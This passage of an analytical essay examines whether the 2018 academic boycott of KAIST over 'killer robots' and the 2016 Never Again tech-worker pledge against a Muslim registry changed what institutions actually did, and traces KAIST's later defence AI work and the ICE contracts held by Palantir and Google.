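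Shin replied within hours. Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears* (2018) quotes him as saying he was "saddened" by the threat and promising that KAIST would do no research "counter to human dignity", including on autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control. He took the wording about autonomous weapons almost verbatim from the professors' demand. The magazine's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018) reports that KAIST issued its denial after the magazine contacted it, so possible bad publicity may have influenced Shin as much as the loss of visitors. Walsh consulted the other signatories, and they called off the boycott on 9 April.

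### Whether the assurance changed the work

The laboratory had the same four projects before and after Shin's assurance. A Hanwha official listed them for Jun in February, and Taipei Times (2018) reported KAIST's own list two days after the letter came out.

| Hanwha's list in February | KAIST's list in April |
|---|---|
| AI-based command system | Command and control systems |
| Navigation algorithm for an unmanned submarine | Navigation for large uncrewed undersea vehicles |
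| AI-based aviation training system | "Smart" aircraft training |
| AI-based object tracking | Tracking and recognition of objects |

On 5 April KAIST said it would keep working with Hanwha and continue its defence research. It did change its publicity, removing the news of the laboratory's opening from its website and presenting Hanwha Systems as just an "IT firm", according to Park (2018) in *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'*.

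The assurance therefore probably described what KAIST already planned to do. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) is consistent with this, as it describes KAIST as "clarifying" that it would not work on lethal autonomous weapons. The professors may also have believed the plans were worse than they were. Their press release, reproduced in Conn's *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (2018), said KAIST was developing weapons that would "search for and eliminate targets without human control". Jun's article used that phrase to define AI arms in general, and it gave the armed quadcopters that alarmed people as examples of such arms, not as projects at the laboratory.

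The professors still had good reasons to worry. According to Park, the partners had announced in a press release that they were joining the competition to develop autonomous arms. Hanwha's chief executive had spoken of combining AI with existing "weapons systems". Shin could also have cleared up any misunderstanding in March by answering Walsh's letter.

The submarine was the project most likely to test KAIST's promise. Walsh pointed out that it was unclear how anyone could keep meaningful control of a submarine that was underwater and unable to communicate. But a navigation algorithm steers a vessel without choosing its targets, so KAIST could finish it and say it had kept its word, even if Hanwha later armed the submarine and wrote the targeting software itself.

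Walsh nonetheless called the reply "two significant concessions", meaning the promises not to develop autonomous weapons and to ensure meaningful human control. Russell was more guarded, telling Hsu that "short of repudiating the contract itself, this was the best we could hope for", and that many signatories thought they would need to keep an eye on KAIST's work.

They had little means of doing so, because Shin had not offered to let outsiders inspect the laboratory or publish reports on its projects. KAIST did set up an ethics subcommittee on AI that spring, as Jun reported in *KAIST launches ethics subcommittee on AI* (2018). It also invited Walsh to a public forum on 21 June, where he spoke alongside researchers from Japan, Britain and KAIST, according to UnBias (2018). Walsh was able to argue his case there in front of Korean journalists, but he gained no further access to the laboratory.

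### KAIST's defence research since 2018

Hanwha had hoped to complete the four projects by the end of 2018. There seems to be no public account of whether the laboratory finished them or what it built. KAIST's other military work, which is better documented, has grown.

In 2019 KAIST won a seven-year project to run a Future Defense Artificial Intelligence Research Center. The university announced that two of its professors had also obtained a defence laboratory project on groups of unmanned vehicles. Lee reports in *Hanwha Systems Signs MOU with KAIST for AI Research Collaboration* that the company signed a new agreement with KAIST's graduate school of AI in August 2020, covering joint research and the training of specialists. The boycott had evidently not damaged KAIST's relationship with Hanwha Systems.

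In July 2025 KAIST agreed to set up a Defense Autonomous Systems Research Center with another arms company, LIG Nex1. The two were already working together at an existing KAIST centre on combat that combines crewed and uncrewed vehicles, and on swarms for surveillance, reconnaissance and interception, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KAIST and LIG Nex1 to Collaborate on Establishment and Operation*. In October 2026 the defence ministry opened the first of five planned AI hubs. KAIST will support one in Daejeon that specialises in agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, as Jhoo reported in *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems* (2026). The ministry plans to locate its work on automated target recognition at a different hub.

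None of this proves that KAIST broke its promise, because a university can study swarms without building one that picks its own targets. Interception is the hardest of these uses to judge, because a swarm defending against fast-moving drones may have to act before a person can approve each shot. The organisers of the July 2018 pledge exempted purely defensive systems, but Shin's promise had no such exemption.

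Shin has since left the presidency, and his successor signed the agreement with LIG Nex1. Shin made the promise on the university's behalf, so it should still apply, but nobody is responsible for reminding KAIST of it. The 2025 agreement was a good occasion for the 57 professors to ask for the assurance again, but there is no public sign that they did.

### Why KAIST answered so quickly

The professors addressed one institution, whose president could end the dispute with a letter. Each of them could carry out the boycott by declining invitations to Korea, without asking an employer and with little to lose personally. KAIST stood to lose much more. It had 60 professors working in AI, according to the background notes to the *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST*, and all of them would have lost contact with some of the best-known people in their field.

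The boycott was also meant to end once the signatories got what they wanted, whereas the 2018 weapons pledge commits its signatories indefinitely. The KAIST signatories had to refuse for only five days, and probably few of them had a trip to cancel in that time. It is therefore unknown how many complied, or how many would still have been refusing invitations after two years.

KAIST agreed quickly mainly because Shin did not have to give up a contract, a partner or a project. If the professors had insisted that he end the agreement with Hanwha, he would have had to weigh a defence partnership against academic visits, and he might well have kept the partnership. Even if he had ended it, Hanwha could have looked for researchers at another Korean university.

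A slightly more demanding condition for ending the boycott might have achieved more. The professors could have asked KAIST to publish, and update every year, a list of which decisions a person would make and which the software would make in each of the four projects. KAIST could have agreed to this without leaving the contract, unless military secrecy prevented it. Outsiders could then have checked the submarine project against KAIST's promise.

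### The registry that nobody built

The Never Again pledge began with a similar attempt to get companies to state their position, this time on a registry of Muslims, an idea Donald Trump had floated during his 2016 campaign. The news site The Intercept asked nine technology companies whether they would help build one, and only Twitter publicly refused, according to Mic's *Tech workers vow not to build Muslim registry*.

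In late November a group of technology workers met at the San Francisco offices of Stripe, a payments company, to discuss what they could do. That meeting gave Leigh Honeywell the idea for the pledge. She and her co-organisers released it on 13 December, the day before executives of Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and other companies were due to meet Trump in New York. Honeywell later said they "wanted to change the conversation around this meeting" (Yachot, *How Technology Workers Are Organizing to Resist Trump*, 2017). More than 100 people signed the pledge on the first day, including staff of Google, Twitter and Salesforce (Fortune, 2016).

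After the pledge, Facebook joined Twitter in saying it would not help with a registry, according to Engadget's *Tech workers unite against a potential US Muslim registry* (2016). Within days, Apple, Google and Uber had said the same. Yachot, writing for the ACLU, a civil liberties group, concluded that the activism had "proved effective". The timing supports her, since only one of the nine companies had refused before the pledge. However, the ACLU had hired Honeywell by then, so it was not a neutral judge, and journalists were pressing the companies at the same time.

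Like Shin's assurance, the companies' refusals required little sacrifice. According to Linux Magazine's *Taking a stand for ethical tech*, Facebook said that nobody had asked it to build a Muslim registry and that it would refuse to do so. If no customer had offered a contract, Facebook lost no revenue by refusing.

No religious registry followed, but there are several possible explanations besides the pledge. The United States had run something close to a religious registry after the attacks of September 2001. The National Security Entry-Exit Registration System required male visitors from 25 countries to register with immigration officers. All the countries except North Korea had Muslim majorities. The government stopped using the programme in 2011 but left its regulations in place, so a new president could have revived it quickly. In November 2016 a photograph showed Kris Kobach, an adviser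 to Trump, carrying a plan to bring it back.

On 22 December, nine days after the pledge appeared, the Obama administration announced that it was removing those regulations. Civil rights groups had demanded this for years, so the pledge deserves little of the credit. The Trump administration could still have created a new registry, but it would have had to write new rules and defend them in court.

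The old programme also shows that the government might have needed little help from the signatories. Officials recorded people by nationality at airports and immigration offices, and needed no data from Facebook or Google. The government would have needed technology companies much more for a registry that covered American citizens and inferred their religion from what they posted, searched for or bought.

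In January 2017 Trump instead barred people from seven mainly Muslim countries from entering the United States, which required no list of Muslims already there. Staff at Google and Comcast walked out in protest, and nearly 100 companies backed a legal challenge. Trump's transition team and several of his appointees had said that no registry was being planned.

The new administration most likely never seriously tried to build a registry of Muslims. The pledge may have helped make the idea look politically risky in the weeks when Trump's advisers were deciding what to do, but legal obstacles and wider opposition probably mattered much more. Nobody is known to have asked a signatory to work on such a registry, so this pledge has no measurable compliance rate either.

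### The promise about deportation

The signatories had also refused to "facilitate mass deportations", and the government did want their industry's help with those. The companies had promised much less than their staff, as their statements in December 2016 concerned the registry. The Intercept later asked companies whether they would supply data or services for mass deportation. A web developer titled his blog post about their answers *Big tech doesn't seem against building technology to aid deportation* (de Vries).

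Palantir, a data-analysis company co-founded by Peter Thiel, was the obvious test because it already worked for the immigration agencies. A privacy group obtained documents suggesting that Palantir had played an important part in building the Analytical Framework for Intelligence, a government system that combines federal, state and local records into profiles of individuals, including their travel histories and tattoos. In January 2017 more than 60 people protested outside Palantir's headquarters against the use of its software for a registry or for deportations. In a one-sentence reply reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *Trump stirs apolitical Silicon Valley*, Palantir said it would not take part in any Muslim registry but did not mention deportations.

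Three people who signed the Never Again pledge said they worked at Palantir. They had more reason than almost any other signatory to expect they would have to act on the pledge. There seems to be no public account of whether they refused work, argued with their managers, resigned or stayed.

In 2019 students tried a method closer to the KAIST boycott. Within ten days, more than 1,200 students at 17 campuses pledged not to work at Palantir because of its contracts with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), according to #NoTechForICE's *Students Launch Campaign Targeting Palantir* (2019). The pledge named one employer, and each student could carry it out by not working there. It would also be fairly easy to check whether they kept it, because people usually list their employers on professional networking sites, but nobody appears to have published such a check.

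The students were asking for far more than Walsh had, since Palantir could satisfy them only by giving up paying work. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, seems to have accepted the loss of recruits. In 2023 he suggested that companies like his put off two-thirds of potential employees, and he told people who disliked Palantir's work, "Don't work here" (Fortune, 2023). A company that recruits this way ends up with staff who are less likely to refuse anything. Even if all 1,200 students kept their word, they may have had no effect on Palantir's contracts.

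In April 2025 Palantir made a $30 million deal with ICE to give the agency "near real-time visibility" into migrants' movements, according to NPR's *Former Palantir workers condemn company's work with Trump administration* (2025). The deal did not break the company's own promise, which covered only a Muslim registry. A Never Again signatory who worked on the system would have a much weaker defence, because it would be hard to argue that it does not facilitate deportations.

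A few weeks later, thirteen former Palantir employees condemned the company's work for the administration. They said they had believed in its code of conduct when they joined, and hoped to set off a "domino effect" among technology workers (GBH, 2025). It is not known whether any of them had signed the 2016 pledge, and because they had already left Palantir, they had no work there to refuse.

Google had ruled out working on a registry in 2016, but by 2026 it had contracts with ICE and Customs and Border Protection, both part of the Department of Homeland Security. After immigration officers shot dead two US citizens in Minneapolis, more than 900 Google employees signed a petition asking the company to cut its ties with the department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Employees Call on Company to End ICE, CBP Contracts* (2026).

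Signing that petition may have been a way for Never Again signatories still at Google to keep their pledge. The pledge requires people to resign only if their employer forces them to take part, so someone who protested the ICE contracts but worked on something else could stay at Google in good conscience. Nobody seems to have compared the names on the two lists, so it is unknown how many of the 900 had also signed the pledge.

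In April 2026, Palantir published a manifesto arguing that American technology companies must build AI weapons and should not give in to protesters, because the country's adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates". Fortune (2026) described the argument as aimed directly at employee resistance, and noted that Palantir had taken on Project Maven after Google's staff forced their company out. Palantir has a clear interest in the argument because it gained business from Google's refusal.

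### What the organisers expected

The Never Again pledge's organizers wrote on neveragain.tech that "a public pledge makes people more likely to follow through on a private decision". That is plausible, but they do not appear to have followed up on what signatories did. They also asked supporters not to pressure anyone into signing, because immigrants and members of minorities ran greater risks. This probably meant that a larger share of signatories than of workers in the industry overall could afford to lose a job.

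Their list would be a better basis for an audit than the 2018 one, because volunteers checked each signatory's identity and employer by hand. For now the record covers only a few people, and their cases are ambiguous. Honeywell left the software company Slack to work for the ACLU, but nobody is known to have asked her to build anything the pledge forbids. Liz Fong-Jones, who gave the organisers technical help, left Google in 2019 after protesting several of its decisions, but immigration contracts were not her main complaint.

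The organisers do not seem to have said publicly since then whether the pledge worked. The closest thing to a verdict is Honeywell's prediction in May 2017, when she told Yachot that technology workers now knew their power as employees and that "we're going to see a lot more activism". She was right, as almost 4,000 Google employees protested against Project Maven the following year. But they did so by petition, as did the Google staff who objected to the ICE contracts in 2026.
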